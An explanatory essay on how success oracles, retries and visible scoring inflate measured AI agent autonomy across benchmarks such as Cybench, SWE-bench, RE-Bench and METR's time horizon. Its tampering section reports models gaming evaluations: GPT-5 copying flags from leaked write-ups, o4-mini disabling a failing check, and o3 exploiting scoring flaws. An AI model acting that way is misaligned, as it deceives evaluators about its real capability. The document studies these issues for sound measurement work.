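# How access to a success oracle inflates measured autonomy in agent benchmarks

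## What a success oracle is and which agent tests provide one

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by running commands, editing files, reading the results and choosing its next step. Developers, researchers and governments measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a common scoring rule. Older benchmarks mostly had a model pick an answer from a list or write a short text. In the newer, agentic benchmarks that *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes, success means completing a whole task, and an automatic procedure, the grader, compares the final outcome with a known correct one.

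A success oracle is anything an agent can consult during a task that reliably shows whether, or how far, its current answer is correct. Each consultation is an oracle call. A grader normally runs once, after the agent has finished, but some tests provide an oracle by letting the agent consult the grader, or something just as reliable, and then keep working.

Suppose a program must find the secret four-digit code that opens a file, and it reads "correct" or "incorrect" after each try. With one try and no clues, its chance of success is 1 in 10,000. With unlimited tries, it can count up from 0000 until it reads "correct", so it always opens the file and never has to judge when to stop. Greater access to the verdict raises the success rate from 0.01% to 100% without making the program any more capable.

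Oracle access matters because people read agent scores as measures of autonomy, meaning how much work a system could complete with nobody checking on it. Zhu and colleagues say a test has task validity if an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability the testers want to measure. If the testers want to know whether the program can deduce the code from clues, unlimited oracle calls violate this condition, because the program can try every code in order. The calls don't violate it if the testers only want to know whether the program can open the file. Much of the disagreement about oracle access is about which of these capabilities the testers wanted to measure.

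### Grades of access

An agent with no access to the oracle submits one answer without first learning whether it is correct. It has to decide for itself when the work is finished, unless a time or step limit ends the run first. Its success rate under these conditions is the blind score.

A partial check gives the agent evidence about whether it has succeeded but doesn't settle the question. Examples include visible unit tests, which run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected one, and a validation set, the labelled data that an engineer keeps out of training to estimate how a model will do on new cases. Passing these checks is sometimes strong evidence, but the agent still has to judge whether the job is done. When the agent may retry based on its own checks and must choose the final answer itself, its success rate is a self-checked score.

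Evaluators can also run the agent k times, grade all k answers and count the task as solved if any of them is right. The agent never learns whether an attempt succeeded. The grader helps only afterwards, by picking out a correct answer. The evaluator decides when to stop by fixing k.

When an agent can make pass/fail calls during a task, it can submit an answer, see whether it passed, and try again if it failed. Each call gives very little information, but the agent can use it immediately to rule out a failed answer, change its approach, or stop at the first success. The agent therefore needs no skill to decide when to stop. The oracle score is the success rate when the agent can consult an oracle and retry.

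Numerical scores are even stronger oracles because the agent can see how far it has come and whether its last change helped, so it can keep the changes that raise the score and drop the rest. Stopping becomes a judgment again, though, because an open-ended score may have no value that means "finished". Usually the agent either decides to stop or runs out of time.

The ordering is rough, because a benchmark's position depends not only on the kind of call it allows but also on how many it allows and how much each call lowers the agent's result. For example, a hundred pass/fail calls can be more useful to an agent than two numerical scores.

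### pass@k and pass^k

Selection of the best of k attempts has a standard measure, pass@k: the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Evaluators could estimate it by running k attempts over and over, but a cheaper way is to run n attempts at a task, with n at least k, and count the c correct ones. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, use the estimator that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021:

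pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. Evaluators compute the estimate for each task and average the results.

If an agent makes five attempts, A to E, and only A and B succeed, pass@2 can be estimated by counting pairs. The five attempts form ten pairs, and three of them (CD, CE and DE) contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. This estimator is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over repeated experiments, because each pair is a fair sample of two independent attempts. Treating 2/5 as the true success rate instead gives 1 − 0.6², or 0.64, and this method underestimates pass@2 on average.

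The stricter measure pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, estimated as C(c, k) / C(n, k). In the example, only one of the ten pairs, AB, consists of two successes, so pass^2 is 1/10. The same five runs therefore give a 70% chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds, a 40% chance that a single attempt succeeds, and a 10% chance that both of two attempts succeed.

In 2024, Chan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of their machine-learning competitions with one attempt and in 34.1% when the best of eight counted. The older GPT-4o reached 17.0% with six attempts, about the same as o1-preview with one. Without a grader, someone running either model would have six or eight submissions and no indication of which one deserved the medal.

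### Access rules in six agent tests

Capture-the-flag tasks come from hacking competitions, where competitors attack a deliberately vulnerable system and extract a secret string, the flag, as proof of the break-in. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 professional-level tasks of this kind. The agent runs commands on a Linux machine for at most 15 steps. Submitting an answer triggers grading and ends the task, so the submission is nominally blind.

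In practice the rule is less strict, because the grader also checks the output of the agent's commands and counts any flag there as a success, whether or not the agent notices it. Flags also have a recognisable format, such as hkcert22{...}, so an agent that retrieves one from the target server has good reason to believe it has finished. Zhang and colleagues also reported results that counted the best of three attempts. With the same set-up, GPT-4o's score rose from 12.5% to 17.5%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stayed at 17.5%.

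Other versions of the test have changed the submission rule. In 2025, Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, a port in a public library of evaluations that the UK government hosts, allowed three wrong submissions by default before the task ended, which gave the agent limited pass/fail access. The 2026 documentation covers 39 of the tasks and lists no submission setting, so the rule now depends on the agent program the user chooses. Two Cybench scores may therefore not measure the same thing. The difference probably matters less than it would for a four-digit code, because flags are long. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the records of its own runs and found that every model examined had tried to guess a flag at least once, but no guess worked.

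Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built 2,294 tasks from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the project's code, and must edit the code to resolve the problem. The grader applies the edit and runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the original code and must now pass. The second group passed before and must still pass, which guards against breaking something else. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, which presents 500 human-checked tasks from the set, states that the agent does not see these tests, so it submits its edit without knowing whether it will pass. But an agent with a command line can run any tests already in the project and write new ones, which gives it partial checks on its work.

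SWE-bench's public leaderboard mixes simple agents with systems that make several attempts and review them before submitting, and it sets no common rule for how those systems choose which attempt to submit. To compare models, its maintainers instead run every model in the same plain command-line set-up. The newer SWE-bench Pro still uses both new tests and old ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

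MLE-bench, the source of the medal figures above, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The agent has 24 hours to produce a file of predictions. It can send the file to a checking server as often as it likes, but the server reports only whether the file is valid, not its score. Many Kaggle competitions let people submit up to five times a day and see each score on a public leaderboard. Chan and colleagues compare agents with the private leaderboard because they found that people's entries sometimes overfit to the public one. The human medal thresholds therefore come from people who often had numerical feedback, while the agents have to estimate their own standing from the training data. Agents sometimes neglected to use the validity check, and only 82.8% of o1-preview's runs ended in a valid submission.

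RE-Bench is at the other end of the ladder. It has seven open-ended machine learning research tasks, each meant to take a human expert about eight hours. The nonprofit evaluator METR includes it in its own tests, and METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the model could see the entire scoring function on these tasks. An agent that can read the scoring code and run programs can check its score long before the task ends. It is less clear whether the suite limits or penalizes calls to the scoring function.

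In ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games, the success oracle is built into the game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes an agent that is told only to win and must work out the controls and the winning condition by playing. A level ends when the agent meets that condition, so every move is in effect a pass/fail check. Every move also counts toward the score, which falls as the agent uses more moves than a human baseline, but thinking between moves does not. The run stops at five times the human number of moves for a level. An earlier preview of the benchmark penalized moves much less. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the preview ranked agents by levels completed, used the number of moves only to break ties, and let a single game run to 96,000 steps.

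The last of the six is the collection behind METR's widely cited estimates of how long a task AI can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combines three sources: 97 software, machine learning and security tasks from a suite called HCAST, which take people from one minute to about 30 hours; the seven RE-Bench tasks; and 66 software decisions that take people seconds. A program can check success on every task quickly and cheaply. METR averages over separate runs (eight per task in the original work, six now) rather than selecting the best, so the result has no pass@k effect.

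What an agent can see during a run is harder to establish. The RE-Bench part exposes its scoring function. METR keeps most HCAST tasks private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders cannot classify the suite task by task. Kwa and colleagues gave agents the same resources as the human participants, which for some of the shortest tasks included an oracle. People filling in a blank could retry until they got it right or chose to skip, whereas multiple-choice questions allowed only one selection, to prevent guessing.

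| Test | Verdict visible during the task | How often | Cost of a retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, original rules | No; submission ends the task | One submission | No retry after submitting |
| Cybench, 2025 Inspect port | Yes, pass/fail | Three wrong submissions by default | Part of a 30-message limit |
| SWE-bench | No; hidden tests | One graded submission | Own checks cost only time and computation |
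| MLE-bench | No; only whether the file is valid | Validity check without limit | Part of the 24 hours |
| RE-Bench | Yes; scoring function in view | Limit unconfirmed | Time and computation; any other charge unconfirmed |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes; the level ends on a win | After every move, up to five times the human count | Each move counts against the score |
| METR's time-horizon suite | For RE-Bench tasks; rules for most HCAST tasks not public | Varies by task | Part of the run's time and token limits |

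### The time horizon

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, though it is commonly misread to mean that the agent works alone for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

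To fit it, Kwa and colleagues first timed skilled people and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. They used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks. Next they ran the agents and turned every result into a success or a failure. Where a task has a continuous score, a threshold does the conversion; for RE-Bench the bar is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. They then fitted a logistic curve for each model:

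p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The fit gives each model a β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and a horizon, h. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero, so p is one half.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes. With natural logarithms, those two figures imply a β close to 1, which reduces the formula for the odds of success to h divided by t. On a two-hour task, the odds are about 59 to 120, or a one in three chance.

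Where the curve gives a 50% chance of success, individual tasks can differ widely in how often the model succeeds. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra independent attempts would mostly help with the mixed third. Estimating the curve reliably also requires enough long tasks, and in May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite then in use.

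### Leaked answers and tampering

Scores can also rise through what CAISI calls solution contamination and grader gaming, which are both distinct from oracle access. In solution contamination, the agent gets a correct answer that is not its own work and that it would not have in the real situation. CAISI recorded GPT-5 downloading competitors' write-ups of Cybench challenges and submitting the flags it found in them, and o3 reading newer versions of the software it was supposed to repair. Answers can also leak during training, which OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives as the reason for dropping that benchmark. In grader gaming, the agent has not done the task, but the grader passes its incorrect work. For example, o4-mini disabled a check in the code that failed under certain conditions. An agent that uses a success oracle as the rules allow may well produce a correct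 answer by its own efforts, but it is unclear whether it could have done so, or known that the answer was correct, without the oracle's verdict.

Oracle access and tampering can overlap. METR found that o3 exploited flaws in the scoring in 0.7% of its HCAST runs and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench. One explanation METR offers is that a visible scoring function is easier to exploit and may give the model the idea, though it adds that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that the agent software differed. An evaluator who gives an agent access to the grader may therefore also have to watch for tampering, and needs to remove the tampered runs before estimating how much the oracle contributed.

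## The case that an oracle inflates measured autonomy

An agent working alone has to produce a candidate answer, judge whether it is right, and decide when to stop. A pass/fail oracle removes the last two tasks, because the agent can submit candidates until one is marked correct. The case against oracle scores is that they measure how well an agent produces candidates, but readers take them as a measure of all three abilities.

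Suppose a shop asks an agent to find out why its website sometimes charges customers twice. In a benchmark with an oracle, the agent can keep changing the code until the oracle returns "correct". The real shop has no oracle, so the agent has to work out how to reproduce the double charge, decide how much testing is enough, and then declare the fault fixed. If the agent is wrong, the shop finds out when customers complain.

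Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, reviewed how researchers define agents and found that systems count as more agentic when they need less supervision. By that standard, an oracle is supervision, and it is better than any person could provide because it is always available and reliably right. *AI Agents That Matter* also cites an experiment in which even simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on challenging programming problems from 0% to over 86%. The paper uses this result to argue that tests without people underestimate how useful agents are, but the result also indicates how much an agent's success can depend on whoever checks its work.

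Some evidence suggests that agents are particularly bad at judging their work and deciding when to stop. Kwa and colleagues sorted 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and attributed half to premature abandonment, in which the agent gave up partway and submitted nonsense, or submitted a solution without checking it. The count for an older GPT-4 was 8 of 31, but the two aren't directly comparable because o1's failures came on harder tasks. An oracle would have flagged those bad submissions without supplying the right answers.

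More recent agents have shown a similar weakness. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that frontier agents did all the engineering on two research projects without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. According to the group's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), both agents stopped with hours remaining and more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

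### What ten attempts are worth

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability q, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^k, so an agent that can retry until the oracle says "correct" has this chance of success:

oracle score = 1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.2 and k = 10, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so the oracle score is 0.89. The blind score is still 0.20, even if the agent makes ten attempts. On average two of the ten answers are right, but an agent that can't tell which are right and picks one at random has only a 0.20 chance of success. The oracle's verdicts add the other 69 points. They also let the agent stop at its first success, so it makes about 4.5 attempts on average instead of ten.

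This calculation holds only if the checker never passes a wrong answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) notes that a system with a checker could in principle keep generating answers until one is correct, but that the checks available in coding and reasoning, such as unit tests or a language model acting as judge, let some wrong answers through. If the checker passes every right answer and one in ten wrong ones, each attempt in the example has a 20% chance of producing an accepted right answer and an 8% chance of producing an accepted wrong one. The first accepted answer is then right only 71% of the time, however many attempts the agent is allowed.

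Better models may not make up for an imperfect checker. *Sample, Mix, or Verify* (2026) reports that stronger models more often produce wrong outputs that pass fixed checks, and advises remeasuring a checker's error rate whenever the model changes. The score from a benchmark with a perfect oracle doesn't show this problem.

### The effect on a time horizon

The same arithmetic has a startling effect on the time horizon. METR's success curve can also take the form

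p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t and h are the task length and the single-attempt horizon, as before, and b is the slope β. With k independent attempts and an oracle, the agent reaches a 50% success rate where 1 − (1 − p)^k = 1/2, so each attempt needs only p = 1 − 2^(−1/k). For ten attempts that is 0.067, or about one chance in fifteen.

METR (2026) gives the task length at which a single attempt succeeds with probability p as h · (1/p − 1)^(1/b), where h is the length at which it succeeds half the time. If attempts are independent, ten of them have a 50% chance of including at least one success when p is about 0.067, which makes the bracket about 13.9. Ten attempts with an oracle therefore multiply the measured horizon by about 14 if b = 1 and by about 194 if b = 0.5. An agent with a one-hour horizon would appear to have a horizon of 14 hours in the first case and nearly five working weeks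 in the second, with no change in the model.

This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real benchmark. It assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that fails a task once is often likely to fail it again, which shrinks the gain. The multiplier doesn't apply to METR's published horizons, which average over runs.

The slope is also uncertain, and the multiplier is very sensitive to it. METR refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6, counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. These figures imply that b rose from roughly 0.6 to roughly 1, which would cut the ten-attempt multiplier from about 80 to about 14. A few failures on very short tasks can therefore change the multiplier greatly. The multiplier also depends on the far end of the curve, where attempts rarely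 succeed, and METR's suite at the time had no tasks longer than 30 hours to test that part of the curve.

The gap in the illustration is larger still when high reliability is needed. A January note for METR (2026), by one of the main contributors to the time-horizon work, points out that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, especially where mistakes are costly and hard to detect. With b = 1 and a one-hour 50% horizon, a single attempt reaches 98% only on tasks of just over a minute, while ten attempts with an oracle reach it on tasks of about two hours. But nobody can supply the oracle for work whose results are hard to verify. The note also warns that the present tasks can't support estimates at 99% reliability and above, so the exact figures here deserve little weight.

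An oracle could still affect METR's numbers during a run, through the RE-Bench tasks whose scoring function the agent can see. When METR left out all its public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, and METR attributed the drop mainly to losing the model's high RE-Bench scores. It considers those scores legitimate, and explains the drop by Opus 4.6's skill at optimization tasks and the large effect a handful of tasks can have on the result. The comparison can't separate skill at optimization from the benefit of a visible score, because leaving out the tasks removes both.

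### Simple retries on HumanEval

In 2024 developers were building increasingly complex agents for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. LDB debugged its own code, Reflexion wrote down why a solution had failed before trying again, and LATS explored alternative solutions. All three ran their code against tests and used the failures to guide the next attempt. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues suspected that much simpler methods could do as well, and built three baselines to test this.

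- **Retry** called the same model up to five times, stopping once a solution passed the example tests in the problem description.
- **Warming** did the same but raised the temperature, a setting for how random the model's output is, from 0 to 0.5 over the five attempts.
- **Escalation** started with a cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and moved through GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B to GPT-4 whenever a solution failed.

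They ran every system five times and averaged the results.

| System | Problems solved | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| GPT-4 with retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| GPT-4 with warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |

Warming matched the best elaborate agent at less than half the cost. LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues concluded that there was no good evidence that planning, reflection or debugging caused the gains developers credited to them. They called retrying a "scientifically meaningless" way to raise accuracy, but said the elaborate methods might help on harder tasks such as those in SWE-bench.

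This is good evidence that a high score doesn't prove an agent is sophisticated. It is weaker evidence about oracles, because the agents saw only example tests, which are a partial check. Some of escalation's cheap solutions passed the examples but failed the final tests, which helps explain why it scored below plain GPT-4.

The gains were also modest. If attempts were independent and the check perfect, five attempts with an 89.6% success rate each would solve almost every problem, but retrying still left 8% unsolved. Larger gains are possible when the initial success rate is low and the number of attempts is very large. The paper cites AlphaCode, an earlier system for programming contests, which went from near 0% to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. A problem counted as solved if at least one of its ten chosen answers was right.

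The paper proposed reporting cost next to accuracy, so that retries alone could not put an agent at the top of a leaderboard. Some leaderboards now do this, including the OpenHands Index, which *EarlyEval* (2026) draws on. The index records the cost of running recent models on five software engineering benchmarks. A single pass through SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars. Cost figures reveal when an agent needs a thousand attempts, but they can't show whether an agent that needs three could have picked the right one to submit without an oracle.

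### Verifiable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, make a broader argument about what benchmarks leave out. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider the technology transformative, but they criticize how people measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that automates AI research. Most such evaluations use tasks where success is easy to verify. AI has improved rapidly on these, but the three see "a growing chasm" between them and open-ended tasks. They plan regular tests on long, messy projects. In an early result they cite, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote.

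A key question is how far AI can improve through verifiable tasks alone. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* accepts that agents can make AI systems faster and cheaper to run, because anyone can measure speed and cost, but doubts that this leads to explosive progress. Its argument rests on Amdahl's law, that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If half the work in a research project is checkable and AI does that half a hundred times faster, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. People who expect faster change can answer that the checkable share is much larger than half, or that agents will soon improve at the remainder. The essay's findings are tentative, as it acknowledges, because they come from two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work.

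Retries are still useful for some purposes. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators help an agent past incidental obstacles, such as a test meant to keep out bots, and report pass@k for large k where they can. Their aim is early warning, so they want to know the most an agent can do under favorable conditions. They also caution that the results can overstate the agent's autonomy unless evaluators carefully document their help.

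That is compatible with the dismissal of retries by Kapoor and others in 2024, which addressed a different question. Retries can help show whether a task is possible at all, but they are misleading for judging whether a new agent design is better than an old one. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know how often it submits correct work without being told whether the work is correct.

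### What critics of the time horizon object to

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the tasks in METR's measure are all precisely specified and automatically checkable. For such a task, somebody already knows what would count as a solution, and often as progress towards one. The essay argues that these problems tend to be easier than those whose success criteria people still have to discover, although it makes an exception for some famous open problems in mathematics. It adds that developers can train models directly on known criteria, so AI will tend to be unusually good at whatever is easy to benchmark. Like many criticisms of METR's measure, the essay's objection is about something other than oracle access.

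The essay also questions whether time is a sensible unit of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it's unclear in what sense Amundsen's feat was three-fifths as hard. This objection would apply even if no agent had access to a success oracle.

*How to game the METR plot*, written at the end of 2025, makes a more statistical criticism. Only 14 tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, which contained the horizons of that year's leading models, so a few extra successes could move a horizon a long way. Descriptions of the tasks were public, and many involved cybersecurity or machine learning, areas in which developers were already training their models. The essay also suggested that METR's choice of curve produced the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee replied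 in the comments that quite different curves give the same trend, and the essay's author came to accept that the choice mattered little.

METR concedes much of the point about training in its January note. Developers can use any task a program can grade for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that pass a check. To make gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance at all, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do, which it says is hard.

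The objections to oracle access and to checkable tasks call for different remedies. An evaluator can address the first by keeping the same tasks and hiding the verdict until the agent has submitted. But a model trained on thousands of checkable tasks may still do well on similar ones without seeing the verdict. Addressing the second objection requires different tasks and probably human judges. If the agent can ask those judges for a verdict and try again, it still has access to an oracle.

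METR has started to widen its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are making fast progress on the abilities that matter for AI research, and that this progress is becoming harder to measure. Their update includes much longer tasks than the original suite, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review reporting, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results support the critics' case for a gap today, but they can't show whether it will last.

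## The case that an oracle belongs in the test

Much technical work provides ways to check whether a result is right, although the critics' argument assumes that an agent at work has none. A compiler rejects programs with certain kinds of error, a test suite catches others, and a clock shows whether the new version runs faster than the old one. Engineers use such tools all day, so a benchmark that removed them would measure how well an agent works under conditions that engineers don't face.

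### Work that comes with a checker

In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein describes a task that uses a modified version of MD5, an algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint. The agent has to find a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same fingerprint. Finding one requires knowing the published attacks and being able to adapt them, but anyone can check a proposed collision in moments by running the algorithm on both inputs. Hiding the grader's verdict would make no difference, because the task itself contains a success oracle, which a real attacker would also have.

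In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei generalizes from cases like this. Many tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, such as a sudoku, or a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to write but a layperson only minutes to try out. Others take about as much effort to verify as to solve, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. Some are harder to verify. Anyone can invent a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. Writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests beforehand can make a task easier to verify.

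Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is verifiable in this sense to the extent that:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the result of a check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- solutions can be ranked, and not only passed or failed.

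The law rests on the fact that reinforcement learning needs a signal after each attempt, and fast, reliable checks supply many. Wei predicts that AI will master every task that is solvable and easy to verify, within a few years where all five conditions hold. Ability would then have a "jagged edge", with AI much stronger on verifiable tasks than on others. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also calls verifiability the best predictor of what AI will do well. In the passage Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy asks for an environment that an AI can restart and that allows many attempts and rewards good ones.

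Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei also says, hard-to-verify benchmarks struggle to become popular, so there are few to compare with the easy-to-verify ones.

The word "solvable" also matters, because an answer can be easy to check but hard to find. Anyone can check the prime factors of a large number by multiplying them, but finding them is so hard that online encryption relies on that difficulty, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. In June 2026, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* that AI was delivering most of the benefits people would expect if every easily checked problem were easy to solve, while encryption stayed unbroken. A checker makes training and search easier, but it doesn't guarantee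 that either will succeed.

Wei's argument supports giving an agent whatever checker the real task has, but it also implies that scores on such tasks will overstate the agent's ability on tasks without a checker, which is what the critics fear.

One reply is that the checker in a benchmark is often not the one in the real task. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, separates problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with tests included, from problems that people can check only with privileged information, such as the known answers to competition mathematics. SWE-bench's hidden tests are of the second kind, because they confirm a repair that human programmers had already made. An agent that could consult them would have a checker that didn't exist when the bug was new. A reasonable rule is to allow an oracle if it would have existed before anyone had solved the task, which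 permits the MD5 check but not SWE-bench's hidden tests.

Real checks also miss faults. The essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that most products have flaws that buyers would pay to remove but don't notice, because they don't know what to look for. If that is right, Wei's Instagram example is too optimistic. A layperson can confirm that the photos load, but probably not that the site stores passwords safely. METR has found that maintainers would reject many code changes that pass automated tests.

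Where the checker is a person, each oracle call costs that person's time. The consultant John D. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, argues that an unreliable AI is acceptable if checking its solutions is far easier than producing them. A little arithmetic shows how much easier. Suppose a review takes r minutes and each attempt succeeds with probability q. The reviewer will need 1/q reviews on average, or r/q minutes in total. If the reviewer could do the job alone in T minutes, the agent saves time only when

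q > r / T

Kwa and colleagues ran three models on issues from one of METR's code repositories, and the repository's maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to review an attempt. At that rate, an agent has to succeed more than 70% of the time to be worth using on a job that takes a maintainer five minutes. The threshold falls to 17.5% for a 20-minute job and 1.5% for one of nearly four hours. These figures assume that every review is correct and takes the same time, though easier issues generally took less time to review. The models, all from 2024, scored above zero only on the five-minute issues, where reviewing an attempt instead of doing the work saves the least time. Today's models would surely do better on the long ones. A benchmark oracle sets r to zero, so any success rate above zero looks good enough.

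### What checked search has produced

Mathematics makes the best case for search with a checker. In the programming language Lean, people or AI systems can write proofs that a computer can check step by step. An employee of Harmonic, which builds the AI prover Aristotle, explained the appeal on the forum Hacker News under the name maxwells-daemon. The system can search as much as needed, because once Lean accepts a proof there is no doubt that it is correct, provided that the formal statement is the intended one.

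This removes the problem of false acceptance, in which a check passes a wrong answer, as the imperfect checker did in the earlier example. If the checker passes no wrong answers, the first accepted answer is always right, even if each attempt has only a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Failed attempts add to the computation the search needs, but they don't make a proof that Lean has accepted any less valid. The prover also still has its oracle outside the benchmark, since working mathematicians can use Lean too.

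In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written, Lean-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The proofs concern the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. It is almost the same as the determinant many people learn at school, except that the determinant subtracts some terms and the permanent adds them all. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but the proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate permanents in a polynomial number of steps, meaning one that stays within a fixed power of the table's size.

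新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that nobody in over forty years had raised the proven minimum number of steps for an m-by-m table above the order of m² log m. Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, with about 73,000 lines of Lean, and OpenAI's paper followed less than four hours later. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the result and wrote the paper and the formal proof, while staff helped with the presentation.

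OpenAI also released a Lean-checked disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Warren Hirsch's original conjecture was about polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the largest number of edges needed to get from one corner to another by the shortest route, and Hirsch proposed that it is never more than the number of faces minus the dimension. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it remained possible that some polynomial in those two quantities limits the diameter, which is the polynomial version of the conjecture. Huiberts recalls in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that researchers disagreed about whether it was true. OpenAI's model proved that no such polynomial exists.

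These results show that AI can do first-rate mathematics. They show less about how much of the work it can do alone, because people had chosen the problems. Valiant's conjecture had been famous for decades, and Gil Kalai had put the Hirsch question to an open online collaboration in 2010 (Kalai 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). Lean would also have accepted a proof of some dull fact about polytopes, so a model could not have used it to tell which of the two was worth months of a mathematician's attention.

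How the models reached the proofs also matters. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do, how much computing time the model used or how much researchers steered it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many attempts the disproof took, or how many of them the model checked with Lean. The experts' disagreement counts in the model's favor, since the model had no consensus to adopt about whether the conjecture was true. But a system with a proof checker can try to prove both a conjecture and its negation, and see which proof the checker accepts.

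Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement is the theorem in the paper, so a missing premise or an altered definition would pass. The Harmonic employee's proviso allows for this one limitation, and 新智元 explains it. People have to make that comparison, though they need to read only the statement and its definitions, not the 73,000 lines. This is manageable for a famous conjecture but harder when the AI has also invented the concepts.

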